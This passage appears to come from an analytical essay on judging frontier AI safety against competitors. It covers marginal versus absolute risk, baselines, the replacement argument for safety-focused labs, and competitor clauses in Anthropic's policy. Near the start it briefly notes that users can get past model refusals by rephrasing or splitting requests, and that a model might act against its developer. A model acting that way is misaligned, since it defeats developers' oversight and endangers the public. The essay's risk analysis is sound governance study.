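# Judging an AI Developer's Safety Against Less Careful Competitors

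## What it means to judge safety by comparison

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds some of the most capable AI models in existence. The abilities that make these models useful to scientists and programmers could also help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a model might act against its developer's wishes. Developers reduce these dangers with safeguards, which some company policies call mitigations. These include training models to refuse harmful requests, blocking misuse with filters, monitoring what users do, and protecting a model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to run it).

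None of these safeguards works every time. Users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on AI risk. Developers therefore layer several safeguards, which engineers call defence-in-depth. For example, if a model receives 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, training might make it refuse 900, a filter might catch 80 of the remaining 100, and monitoring might stop 10 of the last 20. Ten would still get through, and more would if the same technique worked against both the training and the filter.

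The developer can estimate how much harm those ten are likely to cause, and hold the model back if the harm exceeds some limit. Or it can compare the model with something else, such as the tools criminals already have or a competitor's model. A relative safety standard is a rule that counts a system as safe enough because it compares well, whatever the size of the risk.

Developers now use such comparisons in two ways. Some say that powerful AI will arrive whatever they do, and that their version is less dangerous than the one a careless rival would build. Several companies also have policies that let them relax safeguards that their rivals lack. Both uses depend heavily on what the developer chooses to compare itself with.

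### Limits on the size of a risk

Regulators in older industries say how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft maker cannot meet the aviation limit by showing that another aircraft is less safe.

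Frontier developers mostly work without such limits. Instead, they publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risk from their models. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5% to 25%, and promise not to release such a model until its filters stop 99% of the relevant requests.

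An arrangement like this uses a model's ability as a proxy for its risk, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, but the risk also depends on how many people use the model and who they are. A model that crosses the 25% mark poses a different level of danger when its users are 1,000 vetted researchers than when they are 100 million anonymous people. The frameworks seldom give the probability of harm needed to tell how dangerous the model is in each case. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on whether it defines acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

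Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their probability, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes may arrive late, be too expensive to collect or never become known. Comparison avoids some of this difficulty, because a tester can establish that one model answers a larger number of dangerous questions than another without knowing how many attacks either would cause.

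### Absolute, marginal and total risk

Suppose an invented company, Alder, has finished a new model and worries about one harm, an attack with an engineered pathogen. All of Alder's figures are made up. If its model were the most helpful AI an attacker could get, the chance of such an attack in a given year would be 3%. That is the absolute risk, the whole probability of the harm, not compared with anything else.

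Marginal risk is the difference between the risk from what a developer does and the risk in a stated baseline situation. With the tools of 2023, the chance was 1%. Measured from that baseline, Alder's marginal risk is 2 percentage points.

If a rival's model is already on sale and brings the yearly chance to 4%, Alder's release would raise it to 4.2%, because some attackers know Alder's product and have never heard of the rival's. The 4.2% is the total risk, meaning the risk the public faces from all developers' systems together. Alder's marginal risk relative to the rival's model is 0.2 percentage points.

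These are points of probability, not relative changes, and the difference matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute units by pointing out that a 5% rise in deaths is much worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 heart attack deaths and two shark deaths a year, a 5% rise means 5,000 extra heart attack deaths a year, but only one extra shark death every ten years.

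Marginal risk can be small even when total risk is enormous. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with between three and ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter gave a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to build one decides the outcome, because a safe AI would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and 90% of those cases end in catastrophe, so the total risk is about 89.3%. With only two developers, the chance that at least one builds it is 96%, and the total risk is 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

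The commenter called the model oversimplified, and its results depend mostly on the rule that the first AI settles everything. But the arithmetic is correct. A standard that allowed developers to add up to 3 points of risk would let this third developer proceed in a world where the chance of disaster is nearly 90%.

### Six baselines for one model

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that developers use or could use: human performance on particular tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. Arguments about whether a company should build frontier AI at all use two more. In one, the company abstains and a less careful developer takes its place. The other is collective restraint, in which several developers slow, pause or limit their work together, by agreement or under law.

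Suppose Alder allows itself a marginal risk of up to half a point. The table sets its model against all six.

| Baseline | Yearly chance of attack at the baseline | Yearly chance with Alder's model | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | none (experts answer 70% of test questions) | none (the model answers 60%) | 10 points less skill | passes |
| The world of 2023 | 1.0% | 3.0% (Alder's model alone) | +2.0 | fails |
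| Alder's previous model | 2.6% | 3.0% (the new model replaces the old) | +0.4 | passes |
| The rival's released model | 4.0% | 4.2% (both on sale) | +0.2 | passes |
| A careless developer in Alder's place | 6.0% | 4.2% (Alder keeps it out) | −1.8 | passes |
| All developers hold back | 1.5% | 4.2% (Alder and the rival both release) | +2.7 | fails |

The same model, with the same safeguards, passes four tests and fails two. Nobody has to cheat to get either result.

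The human row is the only one without a probability. From a skill test, Alder learns that its model knows less than an expert, but an attacker with no expert to ask may still gain a great deal from the model. Studies of "human uplift" come closer to measuring risk because they compare how well people perform with and without the model's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the people without the model have internet search.

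*Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Alaga and Chen, 2025), a workshop paper on how developers report marginal risk, examines the gap between the 2023 row and the rival row. Alaga and Chen call a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, "pre-AI", and one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available "post-AI". They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. Alder could truthfully announce that its model adds 2 points of risk or 0.2, depending on the baseline. Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which baseline they mean. They also warn that under a post-AI baseline, the risk each model adds may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

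"Existing AI" could include the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors, and a company might also count systems that it expects competitors to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves these choices open and asks for a clear definition. The choices also change the answer for Alder, which adds risk compared with a rival's existing model but reduces risk compared with a careless model that it only expects. The size of that reduction depends on a forecast.

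For some harms the choice of baseline matters much less. Cyberattacks can happen without AI, so an analyst can look up how often they occurred before and estimate what a model adds. Catastrophes in which an AI system escapes human control have no such record, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these scenarios have no "baseline" in the ordinary sense. The risk before AI was zero, so marginal risk equals absolute risk, and a developer can make the marginal figure look smaller only by counting other companies' AI in the baseline.

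Comparing a model with existing tools is still reasonable. If a model gives an attacker nothing that a search engine would not, strong safeguards on it protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. The comparison is most natural for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the added risk of such a release as minimal if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, leaving many claims of small marginal risk unsupported by measurement.

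### Two comparisons from transport

Railway engineers use a well-regarded relative standard called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). This French principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, as Williams and colleagues explain. If trains under an old signalling system have three serious accidents per 10 million kilometres, trains under the new one must have three or fewer. "Globally" refers to the system as a whole. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk in one place may be acceptable if reductions elsewhere match or exceed it. For example, one more accident at the doors could be acceptable if there were two fewer collisions.

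The railway comparison is trustworthy because the old system has an accident record, the new system takes over its work, and the people comparing them can inspect both. Railways also have absolute limits. Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, describes European "harmonised design targets" that cap the rate of technical failures with critical or catastrophic consequences. If engineers have no suitable reference system and cannot use the other standard method, they must estimate the risk explicitly.

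The demand that automated cars be safer than human drivers is also a relative standard, but a less exact one. Suppose all drivers together cause 10 fatal crashes per billion kilometres, and sober, attentive drivers cause 4. An automated car that causes 7 is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one, so its maker and its critics can both say the comparison supports them. A lower crash rate also does not guarantee fewer deaths. At 100 billion kilometres a year, human drivers would cause 1,000 fatal crashes. If automated cars replaced them all and people travelled 50% farther because the journey had become effortless, there would be 1,050.

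One driver's recklessness barely changes the average for all drivers, and a careless railway company does not lower the standard that GAMAB sets for its neighbour's signalling. A baseline made up of a developer's competitors is less stable, since it can fall when one of them is careless. Williams and colleagues call this kind of baseline unusual outside AI, and find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

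### Building at all, and protecting what one builds

The replacement argument and competitor clauses are easy to confuse because both involve the claim that rivals are worse. The replacement argument is that a careful developer should build frontier AI because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. A competitor clause is a provision in a company's safety policy that makes its safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in at least six companies' frameworks as of October 2025, and the wording varied a good deal.

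The replacement argument is about whether to build. It compares building with a hypothetical world in which Alder stays out, and its conclusion holds only if Alder's model replaces a worse one. If the careless developer releases its model anyway, there is nothing to subtract in the table, and Alder has only added to the total.

A competitor clause applies to a company that is already building models, and it affects how much protection those models get. Here the rival's model is on the market, or about to be, and will stay there whatever Alder does. Alder must show that weaker safeguards on its own model would add little to the existing danger.

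A company can accept the argument for being at the frontier without accepting the argument for weaker safeguards, and vice versa. It might think its presence at the frontier does good and still refuse to loosen its filters to match a rival that has none. Another company might build for profit, without believing that it keeps anyone worse out, and still argue that strict safeguards on its model are pointless while a similar model is freely available. The LessWrong dispute was partly about this distinction. One commenter on *marginal risk is bs* objected that people who work on advanced AI justify it by the belief that their contribution improves the odds of a good future, not by how little risk it adds. The author replied that the post was criticizing how institutions use the concept of marginal risk to justify unacceptable risk-taking, whatever particular people say about their own work.

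The two claims can also conflict. Suppose Alder invokes a competitor clause and lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, raising the yearly chance of an attack from 4.2% to 4.5%. This is still within Alder's allowance of half a point above the rival's 4%. But Alder's reason for being in the business was that a careless developer in its place would have brought the chance to 6%, and its advantage over that outcome has shrunk from 1.8 points to 1.5. If the careless developer's figure had been 4.4%, the same decision would have turned a 0.2-point gain into a 0.1-point loss, and the policy would have permitted it.

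## The argument that a careful lab should build what others would build anyway

Alder justified building AI by pointing to the careless developer that would otherwise take its place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, justifies itself in much the same way. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* recounts that Dario Amodei founded the company in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. It says their thesis began with the claim that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reached the frontier.

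Spelled out, the replacement argument has four premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI on roughly the same schedule whatever this lab does.
2. If the lab abstains, less careful developers will fill its place.
3. The lab's safety work, example and influence reduce total risk by more than its entry adds through competition.
4. A developer may take an option that lowers total risk.

Premises 1 to 3 are predictions, which evidence can support or undermine. Premise 4 is a moral claim, which someone could reject while accepting all three predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, remarks in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that "compared to what alternative?" is only sometimes an acceptable answer to a criticism.

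### How the argument's defenders put it

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" and combines premises 1 and 2 in a single sentence. Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

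The constitution considers what follows if powerful AI is coming. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asserts that it is. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025. He gave his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to dissuade them.

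Anthropic relied on premise 2 in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to hold back models unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The AI Monitor's newsletter article *The Voluntary Brake* summarises the company's reasoning that if a responsible developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

The case for premise 3 goes back to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on the most capable models, which requires an organisation that can both build such models and put safety first. The constitution adds that commercial success pays for this research and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

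### An invented example

Suppose two developers could build the first AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and whichever finishes first settles the outcome. If the careful lab stays out, the rival wins, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the careful lab enters, it wins 40% of the time, with a 15% risk. The rival wins the other 60% of the time, but its risk rises to 33% because it cuts its testing short to stay ahead.

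The total risk with the lab in the race is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 33%, which is 6% + 19.8%, or 25.8%. By entering, the lab has lowered the risk by 4.2 percentage points.

That figure is the difference between a gain and a loss. When the lab wins, it puts a 15% risk where a 30% risk would have been, and it wins 40% of the time, so the gain is 6 points. When the rival wins, competition has added 3 points, and this happens 60% of the time, so the loss is 1.8 points. In general, let *p* be the lab's chance of winning, *a* its risk, *r* the rival's risk without competition and *r′* the rival's risk with it. Entering lowers total risk only if

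*p* (*r* − *a*) > (1 − *p*) (*r′* − *r*).

All four numbers are guesses in any real case, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Case | Lab's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stays out | none | 30% | 30.0% | |
| The lab enters and all goes to plan | 15% | 33% | 25.8% | −4.2 |
| Competition makes the rival far more reckless | 15% | 40% | 30.0% | 0 |
| The lab's own standards slip | 25% | 33% | 29.8% | −0.2 |
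| Both go halfway wrong | 20% | 36.5% | 29.9% | −0.1 |
| The lab's standards slip further | 28% | 33% | 31.0% | +1.0 |

In the last row, the lab is still safer than its rival, and safer than the rival would have been without competition. But the world is more dangerous than if the lab had never entered, because the rival still wins most of the time and is now in more of a hurry. Knowing that a lab is more careful than its rival is therefore not enough to know whether it does any good.

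The argument also depends on the lab's chance of winning. With risks of 15% and 33%, entering helps only if the lab wins more than one time in six. A careful lab that is far behind pushes the leaders to move faster but rarely beats them, so the argument gives it a reason to try to catch up.

### Whether the schedule would stay the same

Amodei claims that powerful AI will come, and that it will come "nearly as fast" if one company abstains. "Nearly" allows for some delay, and a short delay could be worth having. In September 2026 he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that risk prevention has time to keep up. If more time makes AI safer, a lab that shortens that time by joining the race does some harm.

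Suppose that without the lab, the rival would finish a year later and spend that year on testing, which would cut its risk from 30% to 25%. The risk with the lab taking part, 25.8%, would then be slightly higher than the 25% risk without it.

Defenders can reply that a year's delay helps only if someone uses it well. A rival with no careful competitor might spend the year training a larger model. Anthropic worried in 2023 that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier, which would dramatically slow research it considered vital. Abstaining might therefore gain time but remove some of the people who would have used it well. Whether the delay helps depends on who would do safety research without the lab, and on which models.

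The history of Anthropic's founders is the best evidence on whether safety-minded researchers sped up AI progress. In 2019, several of them worked out the "scaling laws", which showed that AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. By the company's estimate, GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and this explains most of the difference in ability between them. The scaling laws helped to justify the expense, but Anthropic says the team also wanted to move towards AIs that could read and write, because it would be easier to teach them about human values. So researchers acting partly for the sake of safety produced one of the large advances in AI capabilities.

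On the other hand, Anthropic reports that the computation going into the largest models had already been growing tenfold a year. Other developers were likely to reach that scale eventually, and someone else could have drawn the same curves. The founders' role suggests this would have happened later without them, though the evidence here doesn't show whether the delay would have been months or years. If the recipe is as simple as Amodei believes, it would probably have been months.

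Anthropic unintentionally ran something like a test of premise 1. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Within about a year, the best publicly available systems had come closer to Claude anyway, so Anthropic had started to release it by March 2023.

This only partly supports Amodei. Anthropic had withheld a product but kept building. Its founders had also helped create the field in which its competitors worked, so we cannot tell from the competitors' speed in 2022 how fast the field would have moved without the founders.

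By 2026 Anthropic's position had changed. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that the company is currently winning the AI race, is preparing a stock market listing and has had two profitable quarters in a row. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. The claim that others will build the same systems nearly as fast is harder to believe of one of the two leaders than of a small company, especially a leader whose models, as Amodei wrote in January, already write much of the code for their successors and substantially speed up the work.

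Still, two leaders are enough for premise 1 to survive in some form. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level and one stops, the other is no further from the goal than before, though it may slow down a little without a close competitor. A single leader far ahead of everyone would have more control over the date, because it could stop and delay the frontier until the others caught up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. If that is right, no single company controls the date.

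Some critics object to calling AI development inevitable. Karpf says that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what markets reward. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei affirms his commitment to racing by saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei has made a similar point against his own opponents. In the January essay, he calls the belief that AI will inevitably end in disaster "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A belief that nobody can slow AI down could be self-fulfilling too, particularly when it comes from the head of a leading company and reaches politicians who would rather not regulate.

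The best reply is that premise 1 is only about what happens if one lab abstains. It can be true even if governments, or all the labs acting together, could change the schedule. In January Amodei was already recommending that democracies deny authoritarian states advanced chips, which he thought could slow those states by a few years, and that companies inside democracies race under a common legal framework. In September he went further and asked the industry to slow down. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the constitution's phrase "coming regardless" a much weaker claim than it sounds. Powerful AI may be coming regardless of what Anthropic does, even if Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government could together delay or prevent it.

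### Who would fill the lab's place

Premise 2 is partly a claim about money and people. The argument assumes that if the lab had never existed, much of what its investors and researchers now do would have happened anyway, at a worse company.

This seems plausible for money. Amodei writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and an investor who wants a share of that can invest in another developer. Ordinary investors don't limit themselves to companies devoted to safety, though perhaps some early backers would have funded only such a company.

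People are more complicated, because some who join a careful lab would never have worked for a careless one. In another invented example, a lab employs 1,000 researchers, 700 making models more capable and 300 making them safer. Without the lab, 600 would be improving rivals' models, 200 would be doing safety research elsewhere, and 200 would have left the field. The lab has therefore added 100 people each to capabilities and safety work. It has also taken 600 people from its rivals, but that benefit shrinks once the rivals hire replacements.

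OpenAI carried on after seven of its researchers left to found Anthropic, and Alberto still counts it as one of the two leaders in 2026. This suggests that a rich company can replace even very good people. But the same case counts against the other half of premise 2, because Anthropic joined the frontier without displacing OpenAI or any other company.

Anyone who finds Anthropic too careless can use the same reasoning. In the invented race, where total risk stands at 25.8%, a third group of founders might believe that their own system would carry a risk of only 10% and expect to win 30% of the time. Their entry would raise the risk from each existing lab by a tenth. If they are right about themselves, total risk would fall to 22.9%, and they should enter. If their real risk is 25%, total risk would rise to 27.4%. They would make the same case to investors either way. Every new lab relies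 on its founders' opinion of their own carefulness, which founders are badly placed to judge.

A more serious problem for premise 2 is the example's rule that only the first system affects the outcome, which means that whenever the careful lab wins, the rival's dangerous system never exists. But if others can build powerful AI nearly as fast, the rival finishes a few months later and the world contains both systems. If either could cause a catastrophe independently of the other, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85 × 0.67, or about 43%, compared with 30% without the careful lab.

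So the idea Amodei uses to support premise 1 counts against premise 2. The easier it is for others to follow, the less a careful lab can replace them by getting there first. Someone who wants to keep both premises has to say what the careful lab would do with its short lead. The commenter on *marginal risk is bs* assumed that a safe powerful AI would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. Perhaps it would, for example by finding and fixing the weaknesses that a dangerous system would exploit. But selling a better product would not stop competitors, and using the AI to stop them by force would create another kind of danger.

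The argument also depends on how careless the replacement would be. It is most persuasive when the alternative is a dictatorship, which Amodei often has in mind. In September he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. If so, the developer that would replace Anthropic is another American company that publishes its own safety framework. The 2025 assessment gave every company less than 25% for defining acceptable risk, which does not suggest that the better ones are much better than the rest, at least on that point. A gap of 15 points between the lab and its rival might be far too large.

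### Whether the lab's influence outweighs the competition it adds

A careful lab that cannot keep competitors out needs to make them safer. In the version of the example where both systems arrive, the lab's entry lowers total risk only if its research and influence cut the rival's risk from 30% to below about 17.6%. In the original version, total risk would also fall, from 25.8% to 21%, if the rival learned enough from the lab to bring its own risk down to 25%. Most of that improvement would come from cases where the lab lost the race.

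#### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic gave several reasons in 2023 why safety research needs the largest models. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods do not work on small models, and researchers have to see how the others change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, researchers will probably need experiments on large models to prove it. Anthropic wrote that paying for access to another company's system would not be enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need to develop the system themselves.

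That last point is weaker than it was. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies with the access of an employee. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety practices and examine a model's alignment (whether its goals match what its developers intend) during training. Examining a model is more limited than running a research programme on it, but if outsiders can have this much access, some safety researchers can work on frontier models without owning a frontier lab.

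The value of the research also depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it. The example gives a different result in each, again using invented figures and a 40% chance that the lab wins.

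| Scenario | Lab's risk | Rival's risk alone | Rival's risk with competition | Total if the lab enters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 2% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| Intermediate | 15% | 30% | 33% | 25.8% | 4.2 |
| Pessimistic | 88% | 90% | 91% | 89.8% | 0.2 |

A careful lab can do little to improve safety if safety is either easy or impossible to achieve. Anthropic similarly said that its research was most likely to have an outsized impact in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, it saw its job as collecting evidence that safety techniques fail and warning the world so that it could stop development.

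A lab may not know which scenario it is in. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, and that people should act as though they may be in a pessimistic one until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. A critic could fairly ask why a company that believes this keeps building. Anthropic answers that experiments on frontier models are how anyone would find out which scenario is real. That is a good reason to build the next model and study it, but a weaker reason to sell it to millions of people. The case for selling it has to rest on the money and influence that sales bring.

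#### Whether rivals copy what the lab does

In his notes on the 2023 document *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak asked whether other labs would pay any attention to safety work Anthropic publishes, and why. He found no discussion of this in the document, or of anyone's incentives.

There is now some evidence for this premise, but less than its importance calls for. Rivals have the clearest reason to copy safety methods that also make a better product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Anthropic acknowledges that people in AI safety often debate whether this "really" was safety research, because it also made models more useful and therefore more profitable. Anthropic believes it was, and hopes that other developers will invest more in safety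 research when they see it producing more valuable models. They may well do so, but a method that spreads because it makes AI more profitable also draws more money into the race, so it could count as evidence for or against premise 3.

Measures that cost money and don't help sell products are a better test of whether a lab's example influences others. Amodei reported in January that at least some companies had said they would pay meaningful commercial costs to stop their models from helping bioterrorists. Safety frameworks have also spread since March 2023, when Anthropic announced that it planned to make commitments of this kind. Anthropic shouldn't get all the credit, because METR also proposed such frameworks that year and nobody can know what would have happened without Anthropic. Companies can also copy a published policy much more easily than the practice it describes.

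The embedded evaluators are the most direct case of copying. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that OpenAI would adopt them too. An outside lobby group could hardly have got this result so quickly. Altman was responding to a rival whose position at the frontier gave its offer some weight, as defenders of the argument have always said would happen. So far, though, OpenAI has copied only a pledge. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed Amodei's call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

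Anthropic's influence on governments looks smaller. Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation that the company had pushed for. In another essay from 2026, he wrote that the transparency laws, export controls and data collection that safety advocates had concentrated on "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." When he called for a slower pace in September, Donald Trump refused and, according to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a Cold War playbook. It is hard to credit a proposal that both governments rejected with many points of risk reduction, even if nobody would have heard it from a company with no models.

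#### What competition does to the lab

Competition can also make the careful lab less careful, as in the row of the first table where its own risk goes from 15% to 25%. Matuschak wrote that founders, funders, employees and the company as a whole all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that any claim by Anthropic that it will resist them needs extended justification. Karpf similarly argues that, with Amodei's call for a slower pace, Anthropic would be asking to set the speed of a race that it is winning and expects to profit from.

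Anthropic admits in the constitution that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. It also writes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition, limited time and immature science shape its own efforts. It still bets that taking part in AI development is better than abstaining, while recognising that many good and reasonable people disagree. Amodei says the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit.

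This is a more honest defence than companies usually give, but it does not answer Matuschak. It suggests that Anthropic sees the pressure clearly, but people can see a pressure clearly and still give way to it. The February 2026 change of policy is some evidence that this is happening. Anthropic had promised to stop on its own if it had to, then decided it could no longer keep that promise while others carried on. Its defenders would say that the promise was a mistake and that keeping it would have let a worse developer take the lead. They may be right, but the same argument could be made for dropping each later safeguard.

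In the invented race, if the rival's risk stays at 33%, the careful lab's risk can drift from 15% to 25.5% before its presence stops doing any good. Nobody can reliably tell a 15% risk of catastrophe from a 26% one, so a lab could drift that far without anyone noticing, including the people who run it.

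## How company safety policies take competitors into account

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, included a promise to pause, with an exception concerning other developers in a footnote. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, that no company had published a framework of this kind before. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, and the idea behind the footnote became the basis of the whole policy.

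### From an emergency exception to a general one

The 2023 wording allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. Ordinary competition did not qualify. If Alder had followed the same rule and its rival had released a model with no filters, Alder would have had to keep its own, since weakening them would not have stopped the rival.

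Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. The earlier version applied only if the other developer was a bad actor and Anthropic needed its own AI for defence. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce the risk to an acceptable level through regulation.

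Anthropic's reason for the exception had also changed. In 2023, Anthropic thought it might need a powerful model to defend against someone else's. By 2024, the reason was that its safeguards achieve less when a rival offers the same dangerous help without them, which may or may not be true in a particular case.

When METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested an exception that a company could use only after exhausting the other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

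Many readers took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding anyway. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them, and that some people lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the 2023 proposal and later led the writing of Anthropic's new policy, accepts that the company was responsible for the misunderstanding.

### A company plan and a plan for the industry

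In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic explains that the old policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. It now argues that society should care about total risk, which no single company controls. So it divides its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

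Anthropic's commitments for itself nearly match its recommendations for the industry on models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and expects these to meet its industry recommendation.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plan for itself differ much more for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer's chief executive be unable to get around the rules. Anthropic thinks meeting these recommendations would probably take security at about Level 4 on a scale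 devised by RAND, a research organisation. Williams and Freund describe Level 4 as protection against theft by states. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's alignment and published reports. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, so the change affects only the stronger ones that future models would need.

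The two rules can lead to the same result. Suppose Alder has strict safeguards that would stop 99% of dangerous requests and basic ones that would stop 80%. If all its rivals are strict, both rules bring Alder to 99%, and if a rival is careless, both allow 80%. The rules differ when Alder cannot tell whether a rival is careless, perhaps because the rival reveals little about its filters. Alder would then stay at 99% under the old rule until it had shown that the rival was careless, but at 80% under the new rule until it had shown that all its rivals were careful.

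This case is probably the usual one, since Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. When nobody can find out what competitors are doing, how much protection a model gets depends on the starting point.

### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

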